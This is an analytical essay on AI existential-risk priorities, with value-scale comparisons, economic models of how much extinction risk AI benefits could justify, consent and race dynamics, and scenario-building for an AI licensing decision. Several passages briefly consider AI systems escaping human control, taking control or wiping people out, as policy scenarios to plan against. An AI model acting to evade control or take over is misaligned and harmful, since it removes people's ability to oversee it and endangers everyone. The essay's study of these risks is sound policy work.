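The suffering-weighted scale lowers lock-in from −10 to −100 and leaves the other values unchanged. Plan B's step becomes 105 units, slightly more than Plan C's 95. Plan A's value turns negative because one-ninth of the probability it takes from extinction goes to lock-in. Lock-in contributes −11.1 to the average value of a surviving future and the other outcomes contribute 8.2, for a total of −2.9. With the other values fixed, Plan A becomes harmful once lock-in is worth less than −73.5.

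This negative result is a reason to deal with lock-in first. If a stronger version of Plan B moved three points instead of two, the average surviving future would be worth more than zero, and Plan A would be worth funding again. The negative result is not a reason to cause extinction, because these scales measure only outcomes and leave out the duty not to kill people.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that each plan can move two points. To match Plan A, Plan C would have to move almost six points on the generous scale but only 0.15 of a point on the demanding one.

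### The case for each priority

Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. People can follow it without agreeing on an ideal society. A devout Christian and a committed socialist want different futures, but extinction would rule out both. Existential catastrophes are also permanent by definition, while survivors can correct smaller mistakes. If they usually succeed, most of the future's value depends on getting through the dangerous period, and designing utopia in advance adds little.

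The rule's scope depends on how large a permanent loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose losing more than half of the possible value is enough. On the demanding scale, every class except the near-best future is then a catastrophe, so the rule supports Plan C. On the generous scale, only extinction and lock-in are catastrophes. Plan B then removes two points of risk and Plan A removes about 1.8, because some of the probability that Plan A takes from extinction goes to lock-in.

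Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a narrower definition of existential catastrophe, which it describes as closer to how people apply the idea. Under this definition, a catastrophe makes it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Only extinction qualifies in the example, so minimising existential risk favours Plan A on all three scales. Two people who say they want to minimise existential risk may therefore disagree about what to fund if they define it differently.

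The narrower definition gives a simple model in which the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability of surviving this century without such a catastrophe, and *F* (for flourishing) is the expected value of the future if we do survive. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates the model with *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as removing every threat to survival.

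There is more to gain from flourishing than from survival whenever *F* is lower than *S*. MacAskill concludes that work on flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as work on survival, rather than 36 times as much, because the larger problem may also be harder to solve. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on controlling AI, but rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems probably need international agreement. Early work on such rules may also prove irrelevant. Forethought accepts that if the case for flourishing fails, it is probably because progress is too difficult. But flourishing is also more neglected, since most people already want to avoid being killed, while hardly anyone is working on how humanity should use distant galaxies.

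The generous scale shows why the size of a problem isn't enough to decide which plan to choose. With *S* at 90 per cent and *F* at 58 per cent, there is still more than six times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival. But Plan A beats Plan C, because most of the shortfall in flourishing comes from limited change and lock-in, which Plan C doesn't address.

Forethought also argues that rescued worlds are likely to be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and *F* at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and *F* at 1 per cent. The average *F* is 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run, and the expected *F* falls to 1.9 per cent. These figures are invented, and the effect could go the other way. For example, if Plan A works by teaching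 developers to control their systems, the same skill may also make lock-in by AI less likely. Spreading Plan A's two points in proportion is a neutral assumption, and a planner who knows how the plan works should replace it.

People who give priority to preventing vast suffering think that misery matters in a way that missing happiness doesn't. In their view, leaving a planet empty harms nobody, but filling it with tormented beings harms all of them. Advanced technology could create enormous numbers of suffering beings, especially if digital minds can suffer. There may also be no limit to how bad things can get, since a larger or crueller dystopia is always worse. In one of the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill compare, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good.

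Most dystopias would be nowhere near that bad, but a small chance of the worst kind can dominate the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lock-in class has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 0 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −10,000. Its average is then −100, as on the suffering-weighted scale. Forethought's model assumes that *F* is positive. When *F* is negative, raising *S* lowers the expected value of the future, as happens with Plan A. Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that he doesn't consider them very unlikely. MacAskill accepts that preventing vast suffering might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how much anyone can do about it.

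The main objection is that a strong enough version of this view implies that an empty universe would be better than a magnificent civilisation containing a few miserable lives, which few people accept. A milder version, in which suffering weighs heavily but enough happiness can outweigh it, avoids this problem and still supports Plan B in the example.

Other people give most weight to those who are alive now. Extinction would kill them, and they have claims on their governments that merely possible people lack. This view also requires fewer guesses about the distant future, and it can justify large precautions. The US government values preventing a death at about $10 million. At that rate, Forethought calculates, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them. A finance minister could fund Plan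 A on those grounds without considering the distant future.

The generous scale is close to what such a person might use, because health, freedom and wealth are most of what anyone alive today can gain. Billions of extra happy people on other planets would add little. But on this view, an extinction that happens after everyone now alive has died matters little. Death from disease is also as bad as death from AI, so people who hold this view may accept some extinction risk in return for faster medical progress.

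### Are near-best futures rare?

Bostrom's rule and the case for flourishing conflict mainly over *F*. If most surviving futures are near-best, improving them can't add much, and a planner should concentrate on survival. If most fall far short, improving them can add a great deal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the optimistic view with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this world, though it seems close to ideal, could lose most of its possible value through a single moral mistake without its inhabitants noticing. Many past societies kept slaves without seeing anything wrong with it. Today, farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, and many people hardly think about it.

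Future societies will face harder questions, and on many of them no option looks good from every reasonable moral view. Treating digital minds as property may wrong most of the beings in existence, but if those minds get full voting rights, their fast-growing population may soon outvote humans and abandon whatever was distinctively valuable about human life. A civilisation of blissful beings who never learn or achieve anything is ideal if only pleasant experience matters, but nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too.

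A toy model shows how such mistakes could compound. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. Near-best futures are therefore rare in this model, even though each factor goes fairly well on average.

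That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average product would be one-sixth, more than five times as high. If a future's value were the average of the factors instead of their product, the average value would be one-half. The model also can't produce a future worse than extinction, because no factor is negative. It assumes that the factors multiply, and the evidence for this comes mostly from examples. The best example is that someone with good health, money and friends can still have a poor life because of severe depression.

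Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument is about how moral views add up value. They call a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. A view is fussy if it holds that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

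Putting an upper limit on value, so that more of the same eventually adds almost nothing, does not avoid this if the limit applies to the whole universe. The universe probably contains many other civilisations, and humanity's contribution is too small to come near the limit. Value still grows almost in proportion to what humanity adds, so the view stays fussy.

The limit could apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, and an equal amount of misery gets halfway to a matching lower limit. Even a tiny proportion of suffering would then greatly reduce the total. If a civilisation filled 10²² star systems with happiness, but a single one contained misery instead, the total would be at most half the maximum.

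Moorhouse and MacAskill find one kind of view that is probably easygoing, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. On this view, a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced by a million galaxies of happiness would be worth nothing, yet adding one pleasant solar system would make the total mostly great. In a comment on MacAskill and finm's (2025) summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (finm is Moorhouse's username), a reader called OscarD proposes removing this oddity by multiplying average welfare by a number that grows ever more slowly as the population rises. MacAskill agrees that this would work, but says it would probably make near-term extinction look very good, because very bad futures would have no matching limit.

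These arguments work well against particular formulas, but less well against the ordinary judgement behind the generous scale. MacAskill and finm say their own intuition strongly favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. Someone who trusts it more than any theory of value can reasonably put that utopia well above 10 on the scale. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because both sides may expect the same events.

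### Whether people would reach a narrow target

Near-best futures could be a tiny share of possible futures and still be likely if people aim for them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether future people would aim for the best outcome.

One hope is that most people will come to agree on what is best and want to bring it about. People already agree on a lot, such as the value of health and wealth, but mainly because these things are useful for almost any goal. Agreement may fade once technology lets each group pursue exactly what it wants. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and faulty reasoning, but people who start with different values could still reach different conclusions, and some may not want moral advice at all. Greater wealth might make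 people more generous, though billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what Forethought estimates their wealth earns each year.

Forethought puts more hope in trade between people with different values. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep this galaxy and leave the rest to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well when two groups each want all the resources for incompatible purposes. It also fails if a few people hold all the power, because they may have no reason to trade and may not hold the best values.

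Trade could also make extortion possible. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them to extract concessions from someone who does. If such threats are sometimes carried out, the suffering could cancel much of what trade achieves, or make the future worse than extinction.

MacAskill's own estimates have changed, which shows how uncertain these judgements are. In an earlier book he put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent, and after further analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, but the comparison with survival would hold even if *F* were several times higher. With an 80 per cent chance of survival and an *F* of 50 per cent, there is still more to gain from improving flourishing than from improving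 survival.

In a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if value depends on a great many fragile factors, any intervention will still leave most of them wrong. It might raise the future from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth, which is a large proportional gain but almost nothing in absolute terms. Worlds where people reliably learn and correct their mistakes contain far more value, so he would rather prevent a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims, or anything else that would derail them. MacAskill replies that the objection works if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five. In the toy model, getting one of five factors completely right doubles the expected value from about 3 to 6 per cent. With 100 factors it also doubles the value, but the value stays close to zero.

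A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objects that if people will probably miss the target, they should make society better at improving instead of aiming at one ideal. In practice, MacAskill recommends something close to this. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and he wants a society that keeps good futures within reach. Both objections support preventing lock-in (Plan B) more clearly than they support Plan C. MacAskill also lists reducing the concentration of human power among the most promising work on flourishing.

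### When citizens hold different scales

A public body can't assume that its citizens share one scale, and it has no neutral way to merge the scales they hold. Averaging the three scales in the example puts Plan B ahead of Plan C by 1.47 to 1.40, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and a near-best future matters equally to everyone. Rescaling each set of values so that its worst and best outcomes are 100 apart puts Plan C ahead by 1.004 to 0.996. The margins are tiny, but the choice of scaling alone changes which plan ranks higher.

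Moorhouse and MacAskill find a much larger reversal when they compare two imaginary options. The cautious option offers a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The ambitious option is far worse than extinction, slightly worse than the cautious option or far better than the cautious option, depending on how they put three moral views on a common scale.

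Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If 99 citizens hold the demanding scale and one uses the same scale but values lock-in at −10,000, that person lowers the average value of lock-in by about 100 and makes Plan A's value negative. It is safer to publish each plan's result under every scale that a substantial group holds, and to state which value judgements would change the decision.

Officials can then look for plans that do well on most scales. Plan B ranks first on two of the three scales and second on the demanding one, but it gains only 0.3 there, while Plan C gains 1.9. People who judge outcomes by the demanding scale could fairly object that such a small gain is not a compromise.

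Bargaining could give the groups more. If half the money buys half the effect, splitting the budget between Plans B and C gains 1.2 on the generous scale, 1.1 on the demanding one and 2.0 on the suffering-weighted one. Each group gets at least 58 per cent of what its favourite plan would have achieved. The groups can also trade across policies. People worried about suffering might accept faster development of AI in return for a ban on cruelty to digital minds, if the others would lose little from the ban. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) supports such deals, arguing that groups competing for power can all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control. It recommends tolerance, democracy and stronger global institutions partly because they make compromise easier.

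A fair bargain needs rules about what each side may do. If officials give in to a group that threatens to make things worse for everyone else, other groups will learn to make threats too. A majority can ban something that it barely cares about but a minority values highly, so voting on each issue separately may miss easy chances to satisfy both. The bargain will also reflect only the values of those who take part. Future people, animals and any digital minds that can suffer have no vote, so their interests count only if some citizens choose to bargain for them.

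## How much extinction risk a large benefit could justify

Building advanced AI could make people much richer and healthier, or it could kill them all. To decide whether to take that gamble, a planner needs to know the highest probability of extinction at which taking it is still better than refusing. Published values for this limit range from under 2 per cent to almost 100 per cent, mainly because researchers make different assumptions about what people would gain and what would happen if they refused.

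### A single gamble

Suppose people can launch an AI once. With probability *d* it kills everyone, and otherwise it raises each person's consumption of goods and services from 1 to *c*. If death has utility 0 and living at consumption *c* has utility *u*(*c*), launching is justified only if (1 − *d*) × *u*(*c*) is at least *u*(1). The highest acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − *u*(1)/*u*(*c*).

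In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates *u*(1), the utility of current life, from the value Americans place on their lives. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. That gives a utility of 6, in units where a 1 per cent rise in consumption adds about 0.01.

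The limit also depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, 6 + ln *c*, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, however rich people already are. With utility of the form 7 − 1/*c*, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125.

| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, 6 + ln *c* | Highest acceptable risk, 7 − 1/*c* |
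|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Hundredfold | 43.4% | 14.2% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Approaches 14.3% |

The last column levels off because utility can never reach 7. A tenfold rise takes it to 6.9, and a hundredfold rise only to 6.99. Even infinite wealth would make life just one-sixth better than today, which can't justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune could justify a 99 per cent chance of extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and many economists assume that utility flattens faster than a logarithm.

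### Growth and longer lives

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year that people use it. They should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the risk. Today a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. Under logarithmic utility the multiple reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and people have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If utility is instead 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent.

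If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should stop once life is worth five times consumption. Life is already worth more than that, so they should never start. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, but they show that the decision can depend heavily on a difference no survey could detect.

In his second model, the risk occurs once, at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk under three utility functions. The last column is for people even more risk-averse than those with utility 7 − 1/*c*.

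| What a successful launch brings | Nearly logarithmic | 7 − 1/*c* | More risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If AI made consumption unlimited, people with utility 7 − 1/*c* would accept an extinction risk of at most 7.1 per cent, half the 14.3 per cent in the single gamble. In this model people would grow richer even without AI, so they lose less by refusing the gamble.

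Longer lives raise the limits on acceptable risk far more than higher consumption does. Higher consumption can improve each year of life by a sixth at most, whereas an extra year is worth as much as any other, except that Jones gives later years less weight. With that discounting, halving the death rate lengthens a life by about a third. That gain alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent, since a three-quarters chance of a life worth four-thirds as much has the same expected value as the original life.

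This comparison treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones accepts that many people would disagree. One reason, given in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. Anyone who cares about what survives them should set a limit below 30 per cent.

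### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent.

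His main example has a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how well the spending works, which Jones assumes rather than measures. In the main example, the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5) and by the number of years (10) gives 3, and spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1. If safety work were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions and risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best budget averaged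 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

These budgets count only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises the main figure from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies more spending to prevent catastrophes even without counting future generations. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

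### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only people who already exist and, in his simplest model, measures outcomes in years of life. In that model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's.

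If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with extinction risk *d* raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *d*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *d* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Both calculations give the last year of a very long life the same weight as the next one. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models partly account for this.

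People can also delay the launch, which gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but each year some of those who would have benefited die. In Bostrom's timing model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year (*r* is then about 0.105), it is best to launch at 18.6 per cent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, or nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is best to wait until the risk reaches 3.4 per cent.

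The model's death rate is too high for a short delay. At one in 40 a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The difference arises because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are decades from old age. With the actual rate, the same formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes around 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less if the calculation allows for today's population getting older.

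For a planner who cares only about people alive now, 62 million deaths a year are still a serious reason against delay. If doctors found another way to slow ageing, waiting would do much less harm, and Bostrom agrees that a much longer delay could then be best.

His more detailed models discount later years and allow safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study. In these models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. He warns that a badly run pause could push research into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses, and corrected code published in 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

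Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper assumed away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its moral stance as a complete view, though he thinks it could be part of a more plausible one.

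### Future generations, lock-in and unknown odds

Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk if refusing the gamble only postpones the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next *n* generations are each as large as today's population. Each will have a utility of 7 if a launch now succeeds or if people wait for a safer AI. People alive today will have 7 if a launch now succeeds and 6 if they wait. Launching now therefore gains 1 unit for the present generation but risks 7 units for every generation, including this one. The highest acceptable risk is 1/(7*n* + 7), which is 14.3 per cent if nobody counts future people, 7.1 per cent with one future generation, 1.3 per cent with ten and 0.14 per cent with a hundred.

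If refusing meant giving up AI for ever, every generation would lose its extra unit, and the limit would stay at 14.3 per cent however many generations people counted. This explains a surprising result in Jones's second model. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with the utility function 7 − 1/*c*. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because refusing AI would leave everyone who will ever live with a shorter life. The 91 per cent figure makes sense only if nobody could ever build a safer AI or extend lives in another way.

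Waiting can also threaten future generations, because a war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such dangers against the risk of launching AGI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

Jones and Bostrom concentrate on extinction, but people could survive a launch and end up in a dystopian lock-in. Suppose that, in the single gamble with unlimited consumption, a launch has a 5 per cent chance of producing a lock-in with a utility of −7, another invented figure. The highest acceptable risk of extinction then falls from 14.3 to 4.3 per cent. Each percentage point of lock-in risk lowers the limit by two points, because a lock-in is 14 units worse than the outcome people hoped for, while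 extinction is 7 units worse.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a wider set of futures, including some in which people die out long after AI has taken control. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity, with realistic risk aversion, would pay a great deal to reduce the danger and might prefer to give up the technology if some risk of extinction remained. The preference for giving it up reverses only if utility can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

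Most of these models also treat the odds as known. In a single gamble, a planner who is unsure of the odds can average the probabilities that seem credible. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment in 2024 was below the 14.3 per cent ceiling, but their mean was above it, so a planner who used the mean would refuse the gamble. Waiting might also be valuable because it could show which estimates are right.

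### Who may impose the risk

A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that is clearly worth the risk. A company that launches a superintelligence would be imposing a risk on everyone, including people who had refused it.

People's interests differ. In Jones's model, poor people have more to gain from higher consumption and should accept larger risks than rich people. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. A single risk limit for humanity hides these conflicts. In an invented example, 40 per cent of people would accept a 20 per cent risk and the rest only 2 per cent. The average limit is 9.2 per cent, so a launch with a 5 per cent risk looks acceptable, although most people would reject it.

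Averaging years of life is even more misleading. A launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the others 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but almost nobody would think this made it permissible.

The people who decide may also gain more than everyone else. If a successful launch multiplied the owners' consumption by a hundred but only doubled other people's, then with the utility function 7 − 1/*c* the owners would accept a risk of up to 14.2 per cent and the others only 7.7 per cent. People who expected AI to take their jobs and leave them poorer would accept no risk.

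Competition can lead developers to disregard how bad a catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally. If a rival will launch anyway, a developer faces the same catastrophe whether or not it launches first, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when it launches. Warning developers that the disaster would be worse than they thought would therefore not slow them down. Slowing them down requires changing their incentives from outside the race, for example through a law or an agreement that binds them all.

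Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single person could block any launch. The same requirement would also block a ban, since a ban harms people who are dying now and would rather take the chance. Governments already allow roads and power stations that kill some people who never agreed to them. But they can compensate the families, and voters can change the rules afterwards. Neither remedy is available after extinction, so approval has to come before the launch and the standard should be higher.

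*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one such standard, from a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The standard would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The agreement proposed in the paper might delay superintelligence for decades, and its drafters accept that it would give up some benefits and create some risk of authoritarian rule.

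"Public buy-in" is vague, and a vote in one country can't give consent for the rest of the world, for children or for people not yet born. Even so, governments that answer to the people at risk have a better claim than a developer to set the limit, and the developer should have to show that its system's risk is below it. If voters think the limit is too high, they can replace their government before the launch, but they have no such power over a company.

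## Building a set of scenarios

An official who has estimated the odds of each outcome, decided how to value it and set a limit on risk still doesn't know what the years before it might look like. Laws, budgets and treaties have to work during those years, so planners write a set of scenarios that differ enough to test any plan.

### The procedure

Suppose a government must decide by the end of 2027 whether to require a licence for training the most powerful AI models. Officials should first write down the decision and its deadline. The deadline limits what they can learn before choosing. How long the law would stay in force determines how far ahead the scenarios need to run, so a scenario that stops in 2028 would be of little use if the law would last for decades.

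The officials then list every factor that could affect the case for a licence, and keep those that are both uncertain and decisive. The population is almost certain to age, so they include ageing as background in every scenario. Which of two similar companies will lead the field in 2029 is uncertain, but it would barely change the case for a licence, so they leave it out. Three factors remain: whether AI progress stalls, continues steadily or speeds itself up; whether developers can control highly capable systems; and whether few or many organisations hold those systems.

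These factors give 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2), but some aren't worth separating. If progress stalls, nobody builds a system too capable to control, so the control factor doesn't apply and four combinations become two. If AI speeds up its own development and nobody can control it, who built it hardly matters, so two more combinations become one. Nine remain, and the officials choose five to write up.

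| Story (invented) | Progress | Control | Holders | Where it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long pause | Stalls | Not needed | Many | Limited change |
| The cartel | Steady | Works | Few | Dystopian lock-in |
| The crowded market | Steady | Works | Many | Good but flawed future |
| The runaway | Speeds itself up | Fails | Few or many | Extinction |
| Shared abundance | Speeds itself up | Works | Many | Near-best future |

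The last column is a matter of judgement, because the same conditions can lead to different endings. The cartel, for example, might break up after ten years. If two endings seem about equally plausible, the officials can write both.

Each story should explain who acts, when and why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from RAND, separates three dates that people often run together: when a system first has an ability, when organisations put it into wide use, and when society visibly changes. The gaps matter for the licence because a dangerous system could exist inside a company years before economists notice any effect. The review also describes 2024 exercises in which people role-played a crisis over advanced AI. Their recommendations varied greatly with how they defined the technology and how much warning they thought they had, so each story should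 state both.

Finally, the officials check that the set includes a story that could end in extinction and one that could end in a near-best future. They need the first to ask whether the licence would help to prevent extinction, and the second to ask what the licence might delay.

### Choosing a method

The simplest way to turn factors into stories is the two-by-two grid, long associated with planners at the oil company Shell. A planner picks two factors, takes the two extremes of each and writes a story for each of the four cells. An official could explain a grid of speed of progress against number of holders to a minister in a few minutes. But it would leave out the control factor, so each fast-progress cell would include both futures in which AI kills everyone and futures in which it ends poverty.

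Grids can also include middle values. In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, proposed a three-by-three grid that combined two existing lists. The economist Anton Korinek's list covered business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for advanced AI) in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic's list covered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic views of how hard it is to make AI safe. Studying the two factors together is useful because the better arrival time may depend on how hard safety is. A later arrival may look better when timing is judged alone, but if safety turns out to be easy, an early arrival may be better because people get the benefits sooner.

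Morphological analysis can handle more factors. Planners give each factor a column in a table, list its possible values underneath and remove combinations that can't occur. The UK government used this method to build its AI scenarios for 2030, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The method keeps every factor the planners thought important, but they must make many small judgements about which values can coexist, and outsiders can check these only if the planners publish them.

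Scenarios can be built with a decision tree, in which each answer either leads to another question or identifies a scenario. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, uses three questions to distinguish five futures. The first is whether AI progress stalls, which gives "AI-Fizzle". If it doesn't, the second is whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and the third is whether the result is good or bad. If civilisation does continue in that form, the good result is "Futurama" and the bad one is "AI-Dystopia". If not, the good result is "Singularia", in which AIs act as benevolent gods toward people, and the bad one is "Paperclipalypse", in which they wipe people out. Three yes-or-no questions would normally give eight combinations, but this tree has only five outcomes because the last two questions are unnecessary if AI fizzles.

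The rules needed also differ between worlds. Aaronson and Barak think regulation matters little in AI-Fizzle, while Futurama needs competition law and open science to stop it from turning into AI-Dystopia. Rules would be unnecessary if people knew they were heading for Singularia, and perhaps useless against Paperclipalypse unless armies enforced a worldwide ban. These last two conclusions follow only if the branch is fixed in advance. A licensing rule that could change which of the two worlds people reach would matter more than any other. Officials who plan with a scenario tree should mark the branches that their choices affect.

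A single detailed narrative gives up breadth for depth. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, written in 2021, follows one timeline for AI, as does "AI 2027", a later project he led. Supporters argue that such stories force critics to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can make an implausible whole, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes. For example, if each of ten steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story would have only about an 11 per cent chance. A narrative could still help with the licence, for example by showing that inspectors would need powers before a particular training run begins, but it can't show how the licence would work in any other future.

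### Working backwards from success

Planners can also start with a good outcome and ask what would have to happen first. Convergence Analysis recommends developing "theories of victory", which describe how people could avert an existential catastrophe. It argues that designing a strategy to reach one particular result is more straightforward than designing one to avoid a set of disasters.

In the licence example, suppose success means that by 2045 nobody can run a superintelligence without approval from outside inspectors. The inspectors would first need to be able to detect large training runs anywhere in the world, perhaps by 2035. That would require a treaty giving them access to data centres, perhaps by 2032, and governments may not sign one until a few countries have shown that licensing works at home. The dates are invented, but by working backwards officials can see a reason for the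 licence that they might miss by working forwards. Even if the licence did little to reduce the danger at home, it could make the treaty possible.

A theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable, meaning that the yearly risk of catastrophe should keep falling. If that risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, a society would have about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. A less sustainable success can still be worthwhile if it gives people time to develop a better one.

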